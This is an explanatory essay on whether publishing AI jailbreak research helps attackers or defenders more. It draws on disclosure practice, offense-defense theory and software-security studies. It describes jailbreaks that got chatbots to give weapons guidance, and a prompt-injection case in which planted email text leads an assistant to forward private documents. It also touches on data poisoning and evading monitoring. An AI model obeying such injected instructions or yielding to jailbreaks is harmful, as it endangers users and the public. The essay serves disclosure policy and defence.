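# Does publishing research on AI attacks help attackers or defenders more?

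## What is published, who attacks and who defends

AI attack researchers find and document ways to deliberately make AI systems fail or misbehave. They include academics, government institutes, non-profits, AI companies and many hobbyists. Their findings help both people who want to repair AI systems and people who want to abuse them, so they must decide how much of each finding to publish, and when.

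Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a commercial chatbot to give detailed help with weapons, which it normally refuses to do. She can keep quiet, which leaves the flaw open for the next person who finds it. She can tell the company, though her message may go unread. She can publish a description of the weakness without the prompt, which warns other companies but may also let a skilled stranger rebuild the attack. Or she can publish everything at once, so that the company's engineers and anyone who wants a weapon learn of it at the same time.

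Developers may not respond when someone reports an attack to them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one such case. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, wrote to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes the Grok models. He reported a technique that worked across many kinds of harmful request and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account, without the company's side, but it shows why telling the developer isn't always enough.

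### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. Finally, in safety training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. Kumari, in the newspaper guide *Explained*, traces jailbreaks to the gap between these last two aims. The model has learned both to comply and to refuse, and the wording of a request can determine which it does. The tendency to refuse is spread across an enormous number of numerical parameters, so an engineer who learns that it has failed cannot correct a faulty line of code, as she could with ordinary software.

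Developers know that refusal training fails, so they put other layers around the model. "Safeguards" are all the measures a developer uses to stop misuse: refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Monitoring means reviewing how the system is used, often afterwards, to find people who seem to be misusing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) groups such measures into those applied to the model and those applied to the system around it. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

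These layers also block some harmless requests. In its account of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the low-risk and harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, and says that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A security professional's innocent question may fall within it. So when a developer responds to a new jailbreak by tightening its classifiers, ordinary users have more harmless requests blocked.

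It is harder to judge how well the layers work than companies or their critics tend to suggest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies roughly measured this by how long his team took to break a model. One model took about ten minutes, with an attack that was already public. A second, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The time also varied widely by subject. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, because the developer had focused on biology. Davies said his team had broken every model it had tried.

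FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, later reported a more encouraging result. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its staff built a toolkit that recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks into several hundred thousand prompts, and they found no universal jailbreak against the two strongest of the four models. This is compatible with the earlier result, because such a toolkit is a weaker test than specialists who work full-time on inventing new jailbreaks, and failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists.

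### The attacks, and the people on each side

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many produce only a rude remark or a fact found in any library. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. Davies likens it to a recipe that someone can reuse to get accurate help through the many exchanges that a difficult project takes. Most of the worry about publication concerns universal jailbreaks.

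In prompt injection, unlike jailbreaking, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and these make the system act against its user. For instance, an assistant that sorts someone's email may come across a message with instructions to forward private documents to a stranger. The assistant may follow them because it receives both its user's orders and the contents of the mailbox as text, and has no dependable way to tell them apart.

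In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker has chosen. In model extraction, an attacker questions a model at length and uses the answers to build a copy of it or work out its parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot change copies already downloaded. Davies reported much less progress on safeguards where attackers hold the parameters, since they can remove the guardrails.

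Attackers have varied motives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work. Many others jailbreak models for fun. The main defender is the model's developer, because only the developer can alter a model that it hosts. Other defenders include rival developers whose models may share the weakness, businesses that build products on those models, and governments. Researchers use attackers' methods to help defenders, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a flaw may also be admitting to a violation.

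### What a publication can contain

To "publish a jailbreak" can mean several quite different things. In rough order of how directly a reader could use them, the researcher could release:

- the bare finding that a flaw exists, perhaps with a success rate;
- the idea behind it, such as the general kind of framing that gets past refusal training;
- the full method, in enough detail for another specialist to repeat the work;
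- code that carries out the attack or produces new versions of it;
- the working attack strings, ready to paste.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that, in AI research generally, a strong scientific insight most helps highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it alone, while code most helps less capable people, since an expert could rebuild it from the paper. Jailbreaks can help people with even less skill than most research does, because the finished attack may be a passage of text, and using it may take no more skill than using the chatbot. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against relying too much on leaving out the practical parts, because publication often prompts further work that lowers the barrier for everyone.

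Defenders also differ in what they need. The developer's engineers want the attack strings so that they can reproduce the failure and train a classifier on it. A legislator or a customer needs little more than the finding. Researchers therefore rarely have to choose between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing, because they can send the strings to the engineers and give the others the finding.

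*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how refusals weaken over a long conversation, is a recent case of partial publication. It reports breaking safeguards on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and names the broad framings that worked, but withholds the descriptions of two test objectives and the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. No company was told the results beforehand, on the ground that the framings were already known from earlier papers and so revealed no new technical flaw. That reasoning is open to question, because a company may have believed that its current model could withstand those framings.

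### Routes of disclosure

In private reporting, whoever finds a flaw tells only the developer. Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report and ends with publication, after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period in between is the embargo, when only those who can fix the flaw are told about it. Full disclosure is immediate publication of all details.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws. It takes in reports, arranges fixes with the companies concerned and makes sure an advisory follows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for AI, where they find that private reporting works poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement,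 and Anthropic's terms bar them indefinitely from discussing even fixed flaws without its consent. Anthropic has a less restrictive programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can take part without signing such an agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

How a researcher discloses a flaw also affects how dangerous it is. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks has four components, one of which is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score on that component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale has a similar component, ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, though the forum advises against relying on the scale until it has finished taking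 comments. Both scales measure the severity of a flaw and leave out the good that publication might do, so they aren't enough on their own to decide whether to publish.

AI researchers borrowed much of this vocabulary from computer security, which has caused some confusion. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared mass-produced fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a vendor about a flaw before publishing it. One critic, among two master's students who had rebuilt the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several. But software researchers wait so that the vendor can write a patch. With GPT-2 there was no vendor or patch to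 wait for, because the weakness, if it can be called one, was people's habit of believing what they read.

### The offense-defense balance of a piece of knowledge

Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the "offense-defense balance", a term from the study of war. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) reviews the literature on this balance, whose important works go back to the late 1970s. The theory's most general prediction is that war becomes more likely when attack has the advantage, and peace when defence does. Lynn-Jones had earlier defined the balance as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1.

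Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, informally define the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. More precisely, if an attacker invests A and a defender invests D, a function F(A, D) gives the degree of success the attacker can expect, and the balance describes how effective each side's investment is in producing or preventing that success. Early writers used the term for the capture of territory, but later ones applied it to cyberattacks and much else. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Lynn-Jones had reached a similar view after two decades of complaints that scholars could neither define nor measure the balance, and he advised them to stop looking for a single one.

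Shevlane and Dafoe extend the idea from weapons to knowledge. They define the balance of a piece of knowledge as the relative benefit it offers attackers and defenders in an existing situation. In the notation above, a publication can change F by giving attackers a cheaper method or defenders a better filter for the same money. It can also change D, if the news alarms a company into spending more on its safeguards, and A, by drawing in people who had not thought of attacking. The net effect depends on several factors that Shevlane and Dafoe list, such as whether attackers would have found the method anyway and whether a good defence exists.

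The warning against assuming a single balance between attackers and defenders applies fairly strongly to jailbreaks. A paper might describe a method that works on both a hosted chatbot and an open-weight model. The company behind the chatbot can read it, retrain its classifiers and benefit overall. Nobody can update the copies of the open-weight model already on private machines, so there the paper helps only attackers. Whether the paper helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends on the systems and attackers in question.

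### What the question leaves out

Publication serves purposes other than security. Shevlane and Dafoe say their framework should be only one input to a judgement about publishing. The benefits it leaves out include scientific progress, economic growth, better oversight of research spending and a larger role for civilians in science. They also say that open publication lets outsiders see some of what happens inside AI laboratories, and that without this nobody can hold the laboratories to account for the ethics or safety of their projects.

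The most important benefit of publishing attack research is probably accountability. A company has reason to advertise the tests its model passed and play down those it failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that non-disclosure agreements prevent policymakers and the public from seeing how large the risk of misuse is or how quickly companies respond to it. Accountability can also improve security, since a company that expects exposure may fix problems sooner. But a voter or a hospital choosing a supplier has an interest in knowing that a product fails even if the knowledge prevents no attacks. Students benefit too, because they learn to defend systems largely by studying how earlier ones broke.

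A paper can therefore make misuse somewhat easier on balance and still be worth publishing. How much easier is acceptable depends on how serious the harm could be. For a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, it is difficult to think of an educational benefit that would justify publishing the strings.

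## The factors that decide who gains more from publication

To estimate how much easier a publication makes misuse, a researcher must work out what attackers and defenders would each gain from it. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe set out the factors that determine these gains, after a year in which AI researchers had argued over language models that could write convincing fake news.

After OpenAI held back GPT-2, a University of Washington team was more open with its own model, Grover. They built it to generate fake news because they believed it helps to mimic what a malicious user might do. They published the code with the research, sent the larger trained models to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. They argued that attackers could easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy protects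 very little. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that the dangers were real and were a reason for openness, as in security research.

These arguments came from computer security, where they are often right. Shevlane and Dafoe objected that AI researchers were borrowing them without checking whether they still applied. Each argument is a factual claim that may be true of a flaw in a web browser but false of a text generator.

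### Why armies keep secrets and programmers don't

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, asked why experts disagree so sharply about secrecy. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) concluded that the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong.

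Swire's model has two variables, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*: how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Swire uses the open-source paradigm for cases where disclosure mainly helps defenders, and the military paradigm for cases where it mainly helps attackers. Cases where it helps both a great deal are "information sharing", and cases where it helps neither much are "public domain". A jailbreak that has circulated for a year is probably in the public domain. A new universal jailbreak is a case of information sharing, which is why it is hard to decide what to do with one.

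Much depends on whether attackers can try again. Swire's 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a homeowner who digs a pit in a path and covers it with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but his friends will walk around it. Secrecy therefore works well against a single attack but badly against repeated ones. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, so they learn its defences whether or not anyone publishes them. Such products also have many users whom nobody can warn privately. An army, by contrast, knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve the defences, so it gains little by telling the public.

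A chatbot that a company hosts resembles both cases. Anyone can test its refusals repeatedly, as with the pit. But in a 2004 exchange that Dave Aitel continued on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire pointed out that attackers can't always keep probing a program that runs on someone else's system. The developer can ban an account. It can also order a fix to the model, much as a general could, so a private report may reach everyone who needs it.

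Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera, which can watch a trespasser without revealing itself. A refusal is like the pit, because the attacker sees at once that an attempt has failed. Monitoring that reviews conversations afterwards is closer to the camera. By this reasoning, a paper that explains how to escape a developer's monitoring could harm defenders more than one that shows how to get past a refusal, since attackers would have had more trouble learning monitoring's weaknesses by trial and error.

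The comparison with an army is imperfect because a company wants customers as well as a stronger defence. In later work, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separates an owner's security motive for disclosing or hiding information from its competitive motive. Together, these motives can lead the owner to disclose much less, or more, than would be best for everyone.

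### A race to find the weak points

Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists might use. They distinguish general information, which people can analyse to find unknown weaknesses, from target-specific information, which reveals a known weakness. For instance, a doctoral student used public data (general information) to map the US fibre-optic network and identify its critical choke points (target-specific information).

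One model treats the release of general information as a race between a government and terrorists. In each period, both search for vulnerable targets, the government to defend them and the terrorists to attack them, and general information speeds up both searches. The terrorists may find a better target if they keep searching, but this uses up resources and gives the government time to protect whatever they might find, so at some point they stop and attack the best target they know of. If the government searches much faster, release helps it, because terrorists who wait will find their best targets protected, so they attack early and hit valuable targets less often. If the terrorists search much faster, any release does harm.

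Shapiro and Siegel thought this last case highly unlikely, since small underground groups have almost no capacity for research and only larger ones with safe havens tend to develop any. People who attack chatbots, however, need no haven or laboratory. A company's own testers may still be better at finding attacks, but nobody can assume they are.

In the model, publishing target-specific information has two opposing effects. In simplified form, let p be the chance that attackers know of a weakness and q the chance that an attack on it succeeds. If they attack whenever they know, the chance of a successful attack is p × q. Publication raises p and, if defenders respond, lowers q. Suppose publication makes attackers certain to know, and repairs cut q from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.2. Before publication it was 0.5 × p, so publishing reduces it only if p was already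 above 0.4.

A private report that led to the same repair would lower q without raising p, so it would do at least as well as publication whatever the value of p. Shapiro and Siegel agree that selective release suits information about a specific target, because the government knows whom to tell. But the owner may not want to pay for the repair. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the threat that power plants must be able to defeat, it left out some weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Public reports on the plants' weaknesses did much to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

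Shapiro and Siegel suggest estimating p roughly by asking how easily someone could notice the weakness. Anyone can see trains carrying volatile chemicals near the US Capitol, but an attacker would have to do substantial research to learn that airport swabs miss a certain class of explosives, so the government should keep quiet about the swabs. With AI attacks, p is high for a phrasing that many users come across by accident and usually low for an attack that took specialists months to develop.

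They also warn that defending one site can send attackers to another. If a paper leads one developer to strengthen its model, some attackers will move to a rival's weaker one. The paper may still do good overall, but an estimate based only on the first developer's figures would be too high.

### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe divide the benefits of publication to attackers and to defenders into smaller factors. The first factor for attackers is "counterfactual possession", meaning that they would have got the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it independently or by learning it from each other. The more likely this is, the less the publication helps them.

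Who gains more from publication depends partly on which attackers are considered. Some supporters of publishing text generators said that governments running disinformation campaigns could build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all wrongdoers, not just the most capable. A state agency may need no help, but many other people have less talent and computing power.

Knowledge also has to be usable, which they call "absorption and application capacity". Attackers have to find the research and understand it, and they may then need a great deal of money or further expertise, unless the publication contains everything required. Finally, material meant for defence may help attackers. The Grover team, for example, had a detector for machine-written articles. When they filtered out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they also trained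 the detector on many of those. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. A published jailbreak classifier carries a similar risk.

The people who gain most from a publication have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the researcher releases. Publishing an idea that only a few of the world's best scientists could have had extends the zone upwards to include nearly every expert. Publishing finished exploit code extends it downwards to people with little skill, whom security specialists call script kiddies. Trained parameters mostly help people who understand the method but couldn't afford to train the model.

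The number of people who could use a jailbreak but couldn't have found it themselves can be very large or almost zero. A simple trick that anyone could use and anyone could stumble upon gives few people anything new. The most dangerous release is a working prompt that took experts great effort to find but is easy to use. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), written by researchers including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, leaves out the attack strings, the code and significant details of the algorithm. The researchers say that repeating the attack on a real system would take substantial further research. The omissions prevent unskilled readers from using the attack, but a strong team that lacked only the idea could still benefit from the paper.

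### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders, whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A publication can give defenders an insight, such as how a type of attack works, or simply alert them to a danger. An alert is most useful when there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones matter. Defenders learn nothing from it if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. Large technology companies employ so many AI researchers that they may be the most likely to make a discovery themselves, in which case publication adds less to the defence.

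Three further factors apply only to defenders. The first is how many additional people or organisations the publication leads to work on a solution. The second is whether an effective solution exists. A fairly superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to how the system works. Detecting the attack, where that is possible, may or may not be enough to stop or deter it, and some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. The third is how hard it is to spread a solution. A website's owner can change its code centrally, whereas a new type of lock protects only the buildings whose owners install it.

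The more severe the possible harm, the larger the effect of publication, whether good or bad. Publishing a flaw in Facebook can do more good or more damage than publishing the same flaw in a small website. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of disclosure in this way, including ones designed to favour defence, such as publishing a defensive tool first.

### Viruses, locks and centrifuges

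The framework explains why computer security researchers publish so freely. Software vendors can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other people would probably have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe then discuss fields where at least one of these conditions fails.

Suppose a biologist learns something about how to make a dangerous new virus. If a vaccine is feasible, publishing the finding might speed up its development. But some viruses are extremely difficult to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. In such cases, publication can't protect people in the main way it otherwise would.

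Flaws in locks can be fixed, but the fixes spread very slowly. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He said the only simple and completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys. That would have meant giving up a useful system and replacing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, since publishing such a method was customary in computer security but not in their trade.

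In nuclear engineering, knowledge of the attack hardly helps the defence. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities. A centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker, and the few facts that do help, such as the size of the explosion, reveal little about how to make the bomb.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

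Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish a method may consider the chance that attackers will discover it themselves or learn it from one another. In their view, researchers should not consider the chance that another researcher will publish it, or how little their own paper adds to the existing literature, but should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

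Suppose that five teams are close to finding the same attack, and all five would prefer that nobody publish it. Each expects another team to publish anyway, so it thinks its own silence would achieve nothing. All five therefore publish, which makes their prediction true. Small contributions raise a similar problem, because a line of research can become dangerous even if no single paper is. Critics of OpenAI's caution said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful in a disinformation campaign. Later models, including Grover, began to remove that limitation by using an article's title to guide the text.

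One objection to the rule is that it binds only those who accept it. If four of the five teams publish regardless, the fifth protects nobody by staying silent, and it gives up the chance to release its work more carefully than the others. Many of the people who might publish jailbreaks are hobbyists outside any research field, with no reason to follow its norms. The answer also depends on how one describes the decision. "Publish jailbreaks" seems a poor rule for everyone to follow, but "publish jailbreaks after the developer has had time to respond" may be a good one.

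In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of reason for releasing *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in full, with its code. They said that similar techniques had appeared before, a reason that Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude. They also said that any dedicated team wanting to misuse a model would eventually discover the techniques. This reason counts because it concerns independent discovery, but it doesn't cover the people in the Goldilocks zone, who would never have formed such a team.

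The rule can also favour more disclosure. If every researcher followed *ADVERSA* and didn't report jailbreaks that use known framings, developers would seldom hear from outsiders that a current model was vulnerable to them. Reporting these jailbreaks privately to developers would not help attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe seem right about attacks that only a few expert teams could produce, because those teams can realistically agree on a norm, and even a few months' delay gives defenders some time. But they go too far in disregarding what is already public. If a working prompt is already on a popular forum, no rule for researchers can change that, and repeating the prompt adds little danger. Improving it is more dangerous, because that can turn a fragile trick into a reliable tool.

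### Jailbreaks and social habits

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI research to favour attackers mainly because AI misuse often exploits how people interact. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. That habit is useful, and no company can patch it. Software that detects fake voices would have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices. Warning the public to distrust what it reads may also make people distrust true reports.

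They were writing about models such as GPT-2 and Grover, which malicious people use as tools. A jailbreak attacks the product itself, which usually has an owner. The table compares the three kinds of weakness.

| | Ordinary software flaw | Fake text or voices | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness lies | In particular lines of code | In people's habits of trust | In behaviour learned across the whole model |
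| Who can fix it | The vendor | No single organisation | The developer |
| How a fix spreads | Through updates, or at once on a website | Slowly, as people change their habits | At once, to every user |
| How complete a fix is | Usually complete | Partial | Often partial |
| Skill needed to use a published attack | Some, unless it includes working code | Some, unless it includes a ready-made tool | Very little, if it includes the prompt |

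Jailbreaks are closer to software vulnerabilities in who can fix the weakness and how the fix spreads. Detecting them is also more practical than detecting fake voices, because the developer already processes every request and doesn't need to monitor anyone else's system.

Developers can fix weaknesses in AI models less completely than weaknesses in software. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that providers could often easily patch jailbreaks devised by hand. But blocking one prompt can leave the underlying weakness in place. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* presents an attack that was disclosed to two companies at least six weeks before publication. Both reproduced it, and both were still working on mitigations when the paper appeared. That is only one case, and a whole class of attack should take longer to deal with than a single prompt.

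AI developers also seem less ready than software vendors to receive reports. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that its researchers emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026 and received no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual safety researchers at the company, one of whom promised to pass on the report. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and forwarded their findings to the responsible teams. The paper adds that jailbreaks rarely qualify for explicit rewards and don't receive CVE numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalogue. Without such a catalogue for jailbreaks, other developers have no standard place to learn that their own models may share a weakness.

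The social problem also returns whenever the developer's fix fails. A jailbroken model may write a fraudulent message, and the person who reads it is in the same position as the employee who trusted the chief executive's voice. If the model helps someone make a pathogen, the defence depends on vaccines and hospitals. A central owner makes publication safer only while it can restore the safeguards. Nobody can do that for open-weight models, so they are closer to Blaze's locks.

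Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies their framework to the release of whole models and leans the same way as models become more capable, but stresses that too many factors matter for anyone to predict the outcome reliably. Neither conclusion settles who gains more from a jailbreak paper, because a developer that fixes a hosted model quickly may benefit more than attackers do, even if releasing the model itself would have been a mistake.

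One reader who commented on a 2020 post about the framework worried that people would tick its boxes instead of thinking. The reply was that this framework organises a vague problem without reducing it to precise checks, and that even box-ticking might improve on giving the risks almost no thought. Box-ticking is a real danger if a researcher simply counts how many factors favour each side, because one factor can outweigh all the others. If no fix can reach the affected models, for example, it matters little that their developers would have understood the paper. For a particular jailbreak, the factors come down to these questions:

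- Who would suffer if someone used the attack, and who is able to prevent that?
- Can the developer fix the flaw, how completely, and would the fix reach every copy of the model?
- What could attackers do with the publication that they couldn't do without it?
- Does the attack also work on other models, including ones that nobody can update?
- Would publicity make developers act where a private report would not?
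- Which parts of the finding should the researcher release, to whom, and when?

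## What publishing flaws has done in ordinary software

Computer security has the best evidence on questions like this one. Its researchers have published flaws for more than thirty years, and a few have counted the attacks that followed.

A software flaw usually starts as a programming mistake that testing misses, and it stays in the product until somebody notices it. If that person tells the vendor, engineers write a patch (a corrected piece of the program) and release it, usually with a notice describing what it fixes. Users are protected from the flaw only once they install the patch, which some do within hours and others never do. In the meantime, skilled people can compare the patched program with the old one and work out what the mistake was, so a vendor of mass-market software can't fix a flaw without also disclosing it to them. A company that hosts its own AI model can fix flaws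 in secret because outsiders have no copy of either version.

### From secrecy to deadlines

Before public mailing lists existed, a small circle of hackers, engineers and security staff shared knowledge of flaws privately, and vendors felt little pressure to fix them. In the 1990s, members of lists such as Bugtraq began to publish full details, sometimes with exploit code (a working program that uses a flaw to attack). Linux Today's *Rebooting responsible disclosure* presents the argument that users need to know at once because criminals may already be exploiting the flaw, and that publicity pushes the vendor to fix it quickly. The opposing argument is that users are safer if a patch exists before the details are public.

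eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* recounts that in 2000 a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that gave duties to both researchers and vendors. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* describes a procedure that was essentially coordinated disclosure, and most of the argument since then has been about how long researchers should wait before publishing. In a TechTarget comparison, CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo allowed 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, a company programme that buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120.

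Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and enforced the limit. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw shortly before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Chris Betz of Microsoft complained that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Google soon added a two-week extension for vendors that had a patch nearly ready. Firm deadlines exist because disclosure seems to make vendors release patches sooner, as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* reports.

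Researchers can also sell the flaws they find. The Zero Day Initiative and a similar programme paid up to $10,000 for a flaw, and their owners used the flaws they bought to build protective filters. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites an estimate that a tenth of the flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007 passed through such programmes. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) found some evidence that these markets work. Private buyers who want to use flaws in attacks have paid much more, up to $250,000 by industry accounts. Some pay in instalments that stop if a patch appears, so a researcher who discloses a flaw can destroy its value to someone else who was keeping it secret.

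### How attackers respond

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used a simple model of the two opposing effects of publication. Suppose attackers launch k attacks at random. If a fraction n of all machines have the flaw, and owners have correctly patched a fraction θ of those, about k × n × (1 − θ) attacks succeed. Publication raises k, partly by making exploit code easier to get, but it also lowers n as users take precautions. The model can't show which effect is larger, so they looked for data.

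The researchers used 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet to attract attacks. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks are much easier to tell from ordinary traffic. The researchers recorded the traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it against the known signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some of these flaws were still secret when the honeypots recorded the traffic and became public later, so the researchers could compare attacks on the same flaw before and after its publication.

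The table gives their estimates of how each event changed the number of attacks per machine per day. The first column of figures comes from comparing changes over time between the groups of flaws, and the last from a regression that allows for fixed differences between flaws.

| Event | Comparison of groups, as printed | The same, with one sign corrected | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret flaw becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
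| The vendor patches a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | about 0 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw, which makes it public | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Between the third and fourth periods, average attacks on published but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, yet the printed calculation treats this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign removes two-thirds of the apparent effect of publishing and all of the apparent benefit of patching. The evidence was already thin, since only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks and a burst against a few of them could move every average. Publishing probably raised attacks somewhat, but the data can't show much about patching.

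Another model, which accounts for how long each flaw had been public or patched, implies that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks per machine per day. That is hard to believe because the flaws in the sample drew fewer than one attack per machine per day on average. Arora and colleagues also found that attackers took an average of 40 days to attack a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when a patch came with it. They infer that patches help attackers build exploits. The difference could also arise because vendors are quickest to patch widely used products, which attackers also prefer.

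Honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation. They also count attempts rather than harm, and a thousand attempts against patched machines do no damage.

A much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared attacks on flaws disclosed in the two main ways, full disclosure and limited disclosure (where vendors or security companies learn first). It used 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms, all clients of one security provider. According to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper, the alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the study used a regression for how fast attacks spread, a Cox model for the daily risk that a firm suffers its first attack, and a Poisson model for attack volume.

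After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and each firm's risk of a first attack rose. The total number of attacks was about the same under both forms of disclosure, because attacks that started sooner also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of the same number of firms, had found a slightly lower total after immediate disclosure. Full disclosure did more harm when many flaws were becoming public at once, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overstretched security staff.

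In a blog post on their results, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. They reason that attackers abandon a method when it stops working, so an earlier end to the attacks means that defenders protected themselves earlier. That is plausible, but attackers may also move on because they have already broken into the machines they wanted. The firms in the study were paying a security company to watch their networks, and such firms can probably respond to a public warning faster than a small business or a school. Ransbotham and Mitra say that poorer and less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm.

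Researchers also don't choose at random which flaws to disclose in full. For example, they may do it more often when a vendor has ignored their reports, and such a vendor may also be slow to issue patches. Some of the difference between the two groups of flaws could therefore come from the vendors.

### Attacks before anyone knows

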